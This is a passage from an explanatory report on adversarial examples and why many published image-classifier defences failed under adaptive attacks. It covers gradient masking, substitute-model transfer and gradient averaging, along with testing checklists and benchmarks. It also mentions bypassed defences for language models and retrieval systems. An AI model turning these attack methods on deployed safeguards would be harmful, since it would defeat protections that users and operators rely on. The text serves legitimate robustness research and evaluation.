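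It is too early to say whether Mozilla is right. In October 2026 Firefox 159 fixed another 167 vulnerabilities, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Mozilla had begun to list separately some bugs it used to group together, so this total is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but Firefox clearly still had vulnerabilities to find.

Programmers can usually trace a bug in ordinary software to a specific place in the code. If a program fails to check the length of an input, they can find the line responsible, add the check and test that the rest still works. A neural network's mistake has no such line, because it arises from many parameters that also produce the correct answers. Developers can retrain the model on examples of the mistake, which often fixes that failure, but attackers then look for others.

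Retraining a model can also disrupt the software around it. Evtimov and colleagues describe programs that relied on a particular pattern in a model's outputs. Engineers had to run the old model alongside the new one until they had collected enough new data, so vulnerabilities often remained open for a long time. The researchers found it quicker to leave the model alone and put separate defences around it, which engineers could update as new attacks appeared.

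### Whether the asymmetry makes defence impossible

Defence is possible in cryptography despite the same asymmetry, so the asymmetry alone does not make defence hopeless. A claim about every possible input can be easy to prove when the system has a simple structure, as the linear model shows. Neural networks are hard to defend because successful attacks are common enough to find, gradients help attackers find them, and theory rarely helps defenders rule them out. Any of these conditions could change with a different kind of model or better mathematics.

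Goodfellow and Papernot considered a more general argument for pessimism, the "no free lunch" theorem, but in its usual form it doesn't apply to adversarial examples. According to the theorem, no learning algorithm beats any other on new data when averaged over all possible datasets, which might suggest that all models are equally vulnerable. The theorem holds without any assumptions about the problem, whereas researchers studying adversarial examples assume that a small change to an input leaves the right answer the same. In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether defence was hopeless or the best strategy would favour the defender. Researchers have since proved both guarantees and limits for particular settings.

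Defenders may not need to exclude every failure. *The worst truism in information security* objects to the saying that attackers need to find only one flaw, because many useful protections remove no flaws. For example, a browser can run each website in a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who finds a flaw in the code that displays web pages then needs a second flaw to get out, and may be noticed while looking for it.

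## Why did so many published defences fail?

Many researchers published defences that later failed under other people's attacks. Defence is hard, but these researchers had also relied on their own tests, which made the defences appear to work. Image classifiers have the longest record of such failures, and defensive distillation is one of the best-known early cases.

### Defensive distillation

An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. In defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and others proposed, the developer trains a network with every score divided by a constant T, say 100, before the softmax. The developer records this network's probabilities for the training images, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network of the same size learns from these probabilities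 instead of plain labels, again with the scores divided by T. The developer removes the division when the second network goes into use.

The first results looked excellent. On handwritten digits, raising T from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of an early attack from 91% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

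In the same month, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with a slightly modified standard attack (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). They made a distilled network misread 96.4% of digits as another digit of their choice, while changing only 4.7% of the pixels on average. In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) described new attacks that succeeded every time.

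The defence had worked because of how computers store numbers. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, and in Carlini and Wagner's experiment their average size rose from 5.8 to 482. If an ordinary network gives the right class a lead of 5 over its only rival, the softmax gives the rival a probability of about 0.7%. With a lead of 500, that probability is about 10^-217. The usual 32-bit format cannot hold such a small number, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. The early attacks needed the gradient, so they failed. Dividing the scores by 100 again restored the gradient.

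With their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the distillation temperature T and the size of the change an attacker needed to fool the model. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they had restored the gradient.

### What hiding the gradient does

Distillation had caused gradient masking, which hides the signal that attackers follow but leaves the model's errors in place. Goodfellow and Papernot explain the effect with a model that returns only its most likely label. Suppose a model reports 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat" for a picture. If a slight change to a pixel raises "cat" to 0.11%, the attacker keeps the change and tries another. If the developer makes the model return only the word "airplane", almost every small change leaves the answer the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. But the developer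 has changed only what the model reports, so it still classifies the same altered pictures as cats.

The attacker can get the missing slope from a substitute model:

1. The attacker sends the defended model many pictures and records the labels.
2. The attacker trains a new model on these pictures and labels. This model reports probabilities, so it has a usable gradient.
3. The attacker follows that gradient to build adversarial examples against the new model.
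4. The attacker sends them to the defended model, which often misclassifies them too.

The substitute does not have to be a perfect copy. In the earlier linear example, the attacker changed 1,000 inputs by 0.01 each and lowered a stop sign's score from 0.6 to −0.4. Suppose the attacker can't see the model's weights, but trains a substitute whose weights have the correct sign for 90% of the inputs. Then 900 changes lower the score by 0.001 each and 100 raise it by the same amount. The score falls by 0.8 to −0.2, and the model still classifies the stop sign as a yield sign. Deep networks are not linear, but a similar overlap between models would explain why attacks transfer between them.

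Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation through transfer. They built images that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too. Goodfellow and Papernot report that adversarial training, in the form developers commonly used at the time, also accidentally masked gradients.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved so difficult that several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They considered an attacker who did not know a detector was in use, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew only how the developer had trained it.

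Six of the ten defences did much worse than expected even against the attacker who knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

With full knowledge of the defences, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors by searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Grosse and colleagues had trained a network to put adversarial examples in a separate class. On digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that ignored the defence, but attacks designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

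Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One in effect detected the faint marks that ordinary attacks leave on the blank borders of most MNIST digits. It did not work on photographs, which have no blank border, and an attacker could evade it on digits by leaving the border unchanged.

The detector by Feinman and colleagues held up best. It ran a network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and rejected an image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to fool it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of their images. They then searched for images that fooled many of the random versions at once, and this worked 98% of the time. On photographs the changes had to be about five times larger, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation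 was the most promising direction for future work.

### Nine defences at ICLR 2018

Randomisation looked less promising a year later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attacks. They excluded two that came with proofs and tested the other nine under the threat models in the defences' own papers. Seven relied on gradient masking that results from a defence's design, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients and divided into three kinds. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

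**Shattered gradients.** Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of ten brightness levels before the classifier sees the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed slope is zero. The attacker can replace the rounding with a differentiable approximation, a similar function that has a usable slope. The attacker still runs the picture through the real defence to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient by treating the rounding as if it left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, because the rounded picture is only close to the original, but it is good enough to follow over many steps.

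**Random gradients.** If a defence resizes each picture by a random amount, the gradient differs every time. An attacker who follows one of these gradients is preparing for a version of the model that may never come up again. The remedy is to run the defence k times and average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Averaging the gradients largely cancels the differences due to chance and points towards changes that work on most versions of the model. Averaging ten gradients was enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, a defence similar to dropout, to 0%.

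**Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences clean up a picture in many steps before classifying it. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its steps. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.5, the product is about 10^-30, and if each has a slope of 2, it is about 10^30. Both gradients are useless to an attacker, who can get around the problem by approximating the whole chain with something simpler, or by searching only among pictures that the clean-up would leave unchanged.

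The table shows the accuracy of some defences under attack, before and after re-testing. The datasets and perturbation bounds differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a coarse code for each pixel) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
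| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | Shattered and random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves a picture towards more typical ones) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The paper on random resizing called an attack over many more random settings "computationally impossible", but averaging made it practical. Thermometer encoding weakened the model it was supposed to help, since adversarial training without it kept 47% accuracy at the same bound. Its developers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it could not withstand a strong one. Their own results suggested the attack was weak, because a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should do at least as well as one without it.

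### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they selected from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for published defences in general. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, not only those they broke most easily.

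Developers had often tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence. Others had designed attacks to maximise a loss that could be highest on a picture the model still classified correctly, so even a perfect search could fail. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks built entirely from known techniques, and concluded that the problem was poor testing rather than a lack of tools. One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network in order to disrupt gradients, although the 2018 study had shown that this achieves little.

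Also in 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that did well against AutoAttack. Their classifier receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, partly to imitate the small movements of the human eye. They also noticed that an attack can make a network's final layer classify a dog as a car while its middle layers still respond as if to a dog. They therefore attached a simple classifier to each of several layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax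 adjusts the scores and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so that a single fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Without adversarial training, their classifier rivalled the best existing models. Attacks on it also tended to produce features people could recognise, such as those of a cat when the target was "cat", as researchers had previously seen with robust models. However, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that several weak defences combined were not much stronger than each one alone.

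Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code, which gave slightly weaker models than the best in the original paper. They then strengthened their attack in stages, on 100 pictures from each collection:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
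| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax and transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With a different loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax and the random changes had been masking the gradient. With so few pictures, the final figures could be off by about six or seven percentage points either way, but they are clearly far below the original claims.

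The original version of the re-test, from November 2024, also contained a serious mistake. It reported accuracy near zero, which Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced to the attack code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and the code limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's picture instead of from the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

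Fort still thinks the defence has some value, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked. A better attack might lower that figure. Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the defence. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model, for example that an altered house was a road. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, the standard test is somewhat unfair to the defence. But two pictures with a short list of answers don't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked meaningful.

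### Separating the causes

Some developers used weak attacks. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, was tested with a single step along one random gradient. But a strong attack can require a lot of computation. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise in many small steps, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Computing the gradient through all of those steps takes a great deal of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that AutoAttack fails on such defences because of this memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the approximations that earlier tests had used in place of the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and averaged it over many runs, and judged the heavy computation worthwhile to avoid a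 false sense of security.

A strong attack can also be the wrong one for a particular defence, as AutoAttack was for "Ensemble everything everywhere". In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* described the same problem in research on privacy. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. Developers had tested defences against it only with fixed attacks and settings, and simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more of the data. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence for systems that look up documents before a language model answers. Its detectors use fixed, published thresholds, and the paper reports that an attacker can get past them just by reading the specification. Twelve defences for language models also failed when researchers re-tested them with adaptive attacks, as a later section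 describes.

Programming errors can also make a defence look strong. SABRE had passed review at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference, before Carlini found a bug in its evaluation code (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024). Correcting one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. Its developers then modified the defence three times, and Carlini broke each new version by changing a single line or, in the last case, adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

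The remaining cause is that some defences against black-box attacks never change the model's decisions. They alter the scores the model reports but deliberately keep its chosen label the same. This misleads an attacker who uses the scores to estimate the slope, but the model still makes all the same mistakes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adapted attacks can bypass even leading defences of this type. Better testing would expose the weakness, but fixing it would require a different model.

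### What survived, and why

Two of the nine defences at ICLR 2018 withstood re-testing, and both were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of about 8/255, and a variant by Na and colleagues kept 15% at about half that bound. Adversarial training can work without hiding the gradient, because it changes the model's decisions. Athalye and colleagues took the occasional success of attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model as a sign that its gradient was still usable. Na and colleagues had tested their model with a strong attack from the start and claimed only 16% accuracy, close to the re-tested figure.

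Defences with valid proofs have also lasted, because no attack within the stated bound can refute them. In randomised smoothing, for example, a system classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. Many of the broken defences also used noise, but they relied on it to confuse the attacker, who could average it away. Smoothing does the averaging itself, and its guarantee, which holds with high probability, applies to the combined answer.

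*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) identifies adversarial training and randomised smoothing as the approaches that withstand adaptive attacks, but describes both as unsatisfactory. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, its protection does not carry over to other threat models, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing takes a lot of computation, and its guarantees typically exclude some changes that are too small for people to see.

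Adversarial training can also fail in individual cases. *Auto-ART* cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can produce gradient masking under certain training settings. Developers therefore still have to test the models they train, even when the method has survived re-testing.

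## How should a defence be tested?

Most of the broken defences had passed tests run by their own developers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore set out how to test a defence properly. The nine researchers included some who had broken many defences and some who had built one that survived. Their checklist is still used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

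### The procedure

The tester states the threat model, releases the defence, designs attacks against it, and reports accuracy with and without attack.

A threat model makes a claim of robustness testable. Without one, a critic can refute the claim at once by replacing the whole picture, or the developers can dismiss every successful attack as unfair. Critics must keep to the threat model too. If developers claim that a defence withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a larger change that fools it shows something useful about its limits but doesn't refute the claim. Any secret that the defence relies on must be easy to replace, like a cipher's key, and the attacker must not be able to work it out from the model's outputs. A fresh random choice for each input qualifies, but adding the same random numbers to every output does not, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the output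 they expected from the one they received.

Developers should release their code and the exact trained model they tested, with a simple command that runs the whole defence on one input. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them.

Existing attacks with their default settings are only a starting point, because researchers tuned them to earlier defences. The tester should ask why a known attack might fail on this defence and change the attack to address that. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors included an attacker who knew nothing about the defence, but only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak attacker. They now regret not making this clear, and ask others not to cite the study as support for such weak tests. A tester who invents a new attack should also try it on a model known to be weak, since it is easy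 to design an attack that never works on anything.

Accuracy without attack matters because a defence can cost more than it saves. Suppose an undefended model classifies 95% of ordinary pictures and no attacked ones correctly, while a defended model manages 85% and 50%. If attackers supply a share p of the pictures, the two models do equally well when:

95(1 − p) = 85(1 − p) + 50p

This gives p = 1/6, so the defended model makes fewer mistakes only if attackers supply more than about 17% of the pictures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a real comparison of this kind, in which the break-even point was 7.1%. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the break-even point changes.

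### Checking the attack

When an attack fails, the defence may be good or the attack may be faulty. Several checks can expose a faulty attack, all because an attacker with more freedom can do everything a more restricted attacker can. If the freer attacker does worse, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", something is wrong with the test.

**An attack with no bound should succeed every time.** Without a bound, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the attack still fails on some pictures, it contains an error or is following a useless gradient.

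**Repeated steps should beat one step.** An attack that recomputes the gradient after each step has more information than one that computes it once. If the repeated attack does worse, its steps may be too large, or the gradient near the original picture may be misleading. The tester can plot the loss after each step to see whether the attack is making progress.

**White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones.** An attacker who knows the model's parameters can ignore them and run the black-box attack. If the black-box attack succeeds more often, the defence is probably masking the model's gradient.

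**Attacks should succeed more often as the bound on the change to each pixel grows.** A change of 4/255 is also allowed under a bound of 8/255, so a larger bound can't make a perfect search less successful. The model's accuracy should eventually fall to chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a bound of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same grey square. With ten equally common classes, no model can then get more than 10% right.

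Some published results fail these checks. Shi and colleagues proposed a defence that cleans up each picture before classifying it, and in their tests one-step attacks often worked better than many-step ones. They reported a robust accuracy of about 51%, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues later measured 3.7% in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022).

### A set of results that fails two checks

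Suppose the developers of a new defence test it on 1,000 pictures and publish these invented results:

| Attack | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 8/255 | 58% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 4/255 | 78% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 8/255 | 66% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 16/255 | 52% |
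| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | No limit | 31% |
| Black-box attack | 8/255 | 71% |

The developers claim a robust accuracy of 66%. Accuracy falls as the bound grows, and at 8/255 both white-box attacks lower it more than the black-box attack does, so the results pass those two checks. But the 100-step attack is clearly not working properly, because it lowers accuracy less than the one-step attack at the same bound, and the attack with no limit leaves 31% of the pictures correctly classified when it should leave none.

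A reader can reject the claim of 66% without a better attack, because the one-step attack has already brought accuracy down to 58%. True robust accuracy may be lower still, because the two attacks may succeed on different pictures. Of the 900 pictures that the model classifies correctly without an attack, the one-step attack succeeds on 320 and the 100-step attack on 240. If the one-step attack failed on 60 of those 240, the two attacks together succeed on 380 pictures, and robust accuracy is at most 52%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend recording for each picture whether any attack succeeded.

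The tester can also use the failed checks to decide what to do next. They might find that the defence rounds every pixel, replace the rounding with a differentiable approximation and repeat the 100-step attack. If accuracy at 8/255 then drops to 9%, the defence had seemed robust mostly because the rounding kept the attack from using the gradient.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item. They also suggest doubling the number of steps in the attack to see whether it improves, trying many random changes to the input, and switching off any randomness in the defence to confirm that the attack then works.

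### AutoAttack and RobustBench

According to *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), even papers that tried to follow this advice got the wrong answer. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

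The first is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the bound. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the picture that produced the highest loss.

The second attack searches in the same way but uses a different loss. As defensive distillation showed, the usual loss can have a gradient of zero when a model's scores are very large. Croce and Hein's basic alternative is:

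loss = −(s_right − s_wrong) / (s₁ − s₃)

Here s_right is the score of the correct class, s_wrong is the highest score of any other class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so larger scores alone can't hide a model's gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn.

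The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

Three of the four attacks fail badly on some models. On one defended model, the first attack left accuracy at 89%, while the second and third reduced it to zero. The second was the most reliable, always coming within 12 percentage points of the best attack. AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the published figure for all but one of the 49 models without random components. On that model, it came within 0.03 points of an attack requiring much more computation.

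*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The organisers run the test themselves, using the same pictures and the same bound for every model, for example 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If another attack does better than AutoAttack, they publish the lower accuracy too. They also look for results that fail the black-box check. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 52.4% accuracy for their model, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and its black-box Square Attack did much better than its three gradient-based attacks. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered the accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the other attacks achieve.

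RobustBench remains the most widely used standard test of this kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But it includes no undefended models for comparison, so readers can't easily see how much each defence reduces accuracy.

### Defences that a standard test cannot judge

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. Such features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and each needs its own attack to be tested properly. The organisers accept that this may exclude some good ideas, but they considered it more important for the ranking to be reliable than for it to be open to every defence.

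AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found a flaw in it. The program accepted an altered picture after the model misclassified it once, although the model might classify it correctly on the next try. Fixing this lowered the measured accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The corrected test took nearly 25 hours for one defence.

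Defences that change at test time are at least as hard to judge. Croce and colleagues examined nine that clean up each picture or adjust the model before the picture is classified. The published robustness figures were too high for all nine, and four of the defences made an already robust model weaker. One took 518 times as long to classify a picture as the model it protected took on its own.

In one of these nine cases, the result was misleading because AutoAttack returns the original picture unchanged when it can't fool a model. Kang and colleagues had attacked an ordinary robust model and passed the resulting pictures to their defended version, so most of the test pictures contained no attack. When Croce and colleagues repeated this on 1,000 pictures, the defence appeared to raise accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9%. When they also passed on the altered pictures that had failed to fool the first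 model, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

Another of the nine defences made the model more confident in whatever answer it had already chosen. This hindered attacks that use the model's scores, but an attack that used only the model's labels left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defence.

The best attack differed from one defence to the next. Finding it can be partly automated. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles its own combination of attacks, and a later section covers AI agents that carry out adaptive attacks.

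### What a failed attack proves

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. An attack can find some of the harmful changes but may miss others, so:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack

Every measured figure is therefore an upper bound. For the model by Xiao and colleagues, 52.4%, 18.5% and 7.4% were all valid upper bounds, but the first two were far above the true value. Croce and colleagues note in their RobustBench paper that calculating the exact value is NP-hard even for very small networks. No known method therefore stays practical for all cases as networks grow.

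An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. The developers of one model that reads handwritten digits had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein measured 93.96% with AutoAttack. The true value lies between these figures, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits are undecided. Such a small gap is unusual, because proofs often give a figure far below a model's real robustness, especially if the developers did not train it with a proof in mind.

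Without a proof that a defence works, a failed attack is only weak evidence for it. The evidence is stronger if the attack suits the defence, works on similar undefended models and passes the checks above. A successful attack proves that the defence fails on that picture, provided that the change is within the bound and the right answer stays the same. Anyone can check that the change is within the bound by measuring the largest change to a pixel. This check would have exposed the programming error that Zhang and colleagues later corrected in the first re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

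### Who should try to break a defence?

Carlini and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who should try as hard as they can to show that their own defence doesn't work. This is reasonable, since developers are making the claim and know the defence best. But they would be attacking something they have spent months building and hope to publish, and designing attacks is a separate skill. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defences that developers had tested with adaptive attacks, which shows that developers' own tests can fall short.

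Croce and Hein concluded that it was very difficult to judge a new defence without an independent test. Outsiders have less reason than the developers to stop when an attack fails, and if they test every model with the same attacks and the same bound, readers can compare the results. But RobustML, an earlier website that relied entirely on people submitting independent evaluations, received too few. Outsiders also need the developers' cooperation. Some developers did not reply to Croce and Hein, and others could not supply their models or even their code.

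Developers can also adapt their defences to a fixed independent test, deliberately or not. "Ensemble everything everywhere" did well against AutoAttack but badly against attacks designed to break it. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum, and RobustBench's organisers invite others to submit adaptive attacks. Independent testing therefore can't replace developers' own attempts to break a defence, but it can show how far to trust their results.

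### Threat models that match no real attacker

A defence can pass a rigorous test and still fail to protect against any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found more than fifty papers that used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Most cited security as their motive, but when Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that people couldn't notice, they did not find one.

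Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. A driver who wants to avoid speed cameras can use a clear spray meant to make the number plate unreadable in photographs. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, since their viewers don't mind. The usual bound on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values by far more than the bound allows.

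To show how little the standard rules covered, the researchers tested Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated bound. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which left the digit readable, and typically fooled the model in six tries.

If a model makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, an attacker can submit unaltered ones until it misclassifies one. Many defences increase the number of these mistakes. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how much this matters. He thought the number of mistakes mattered less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

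Goodfellow and his co-authors originally intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept that limiting attackers to small changes doesn't match real threats, but defend it as a useful exercise. A precise bound on the changes settles what the right answer is, an advantage researchers largely lack when they test language models for harmful text. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, who has more freedom.

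Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that evaluation was proving difficult, as the many broken defences showed, and that the best solutions had not carried over to other kinds of change. Failing a test based on small changes is a bad sign, but passing it doesn't show that a system is secure, and RobustBench's organisers say as much about their own ranking. Failure is also a weaker sign if the test gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which real attackers would lack.

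In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) think that this assumption of full knowledge is one reason why companies pay little attention to the research. They also consider tests misleading when neither side can respond to the other. Their software lets an attacker and a defender take turns, and counts the rounds until the attack succeeds. In their first experiments, the attacker had full knowledge and the defender switched at random between several models. The attacker generally won, and adversarial training only slightly increased the number of rounds this took. But even a short delay could help a system that blocks users after a few suspicious inputs.

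## How do models behave when inputs change without an attacker?

Even without an attacker, models can fail when their inputs differ from the training data, for example because a hospital changes its equipment or someone installs a camera in a new place. Researchers call this distribution shift. Unlike in an attack, nobody is searching for the input that does the most harm.

The same input can be an deliberate adversarial example or occur by chance. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model labelled it only "material". His family weren't sure it was an apple, but they could tell it was fruit. Goodfellow counts the picture as an adversarial example because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. A customer who took the same picture by chance would have got the same wrong label.

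### Corrupted pictures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy across common kinds of image damage. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is measured under the worst allowed change.

To measure models' average performance on damaged images, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test pictures, each at five levels of severity. The kinds include noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Because some are harder to handle than others, the researchers divided each model's errors on each kind by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, then averaged the 15 results.

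ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of undamaged pictures, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. The improvement was proportionally smaller on damaged pictures, where ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7 and AlexNet had 100. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that the damage caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, so the newer networks' gains on damaged pictures came mainly from being more accurate overall.

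### A new test set and a straight line

Accuracy can drop sharply even on undamaged pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new test pictures, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing website, similar upload dates and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

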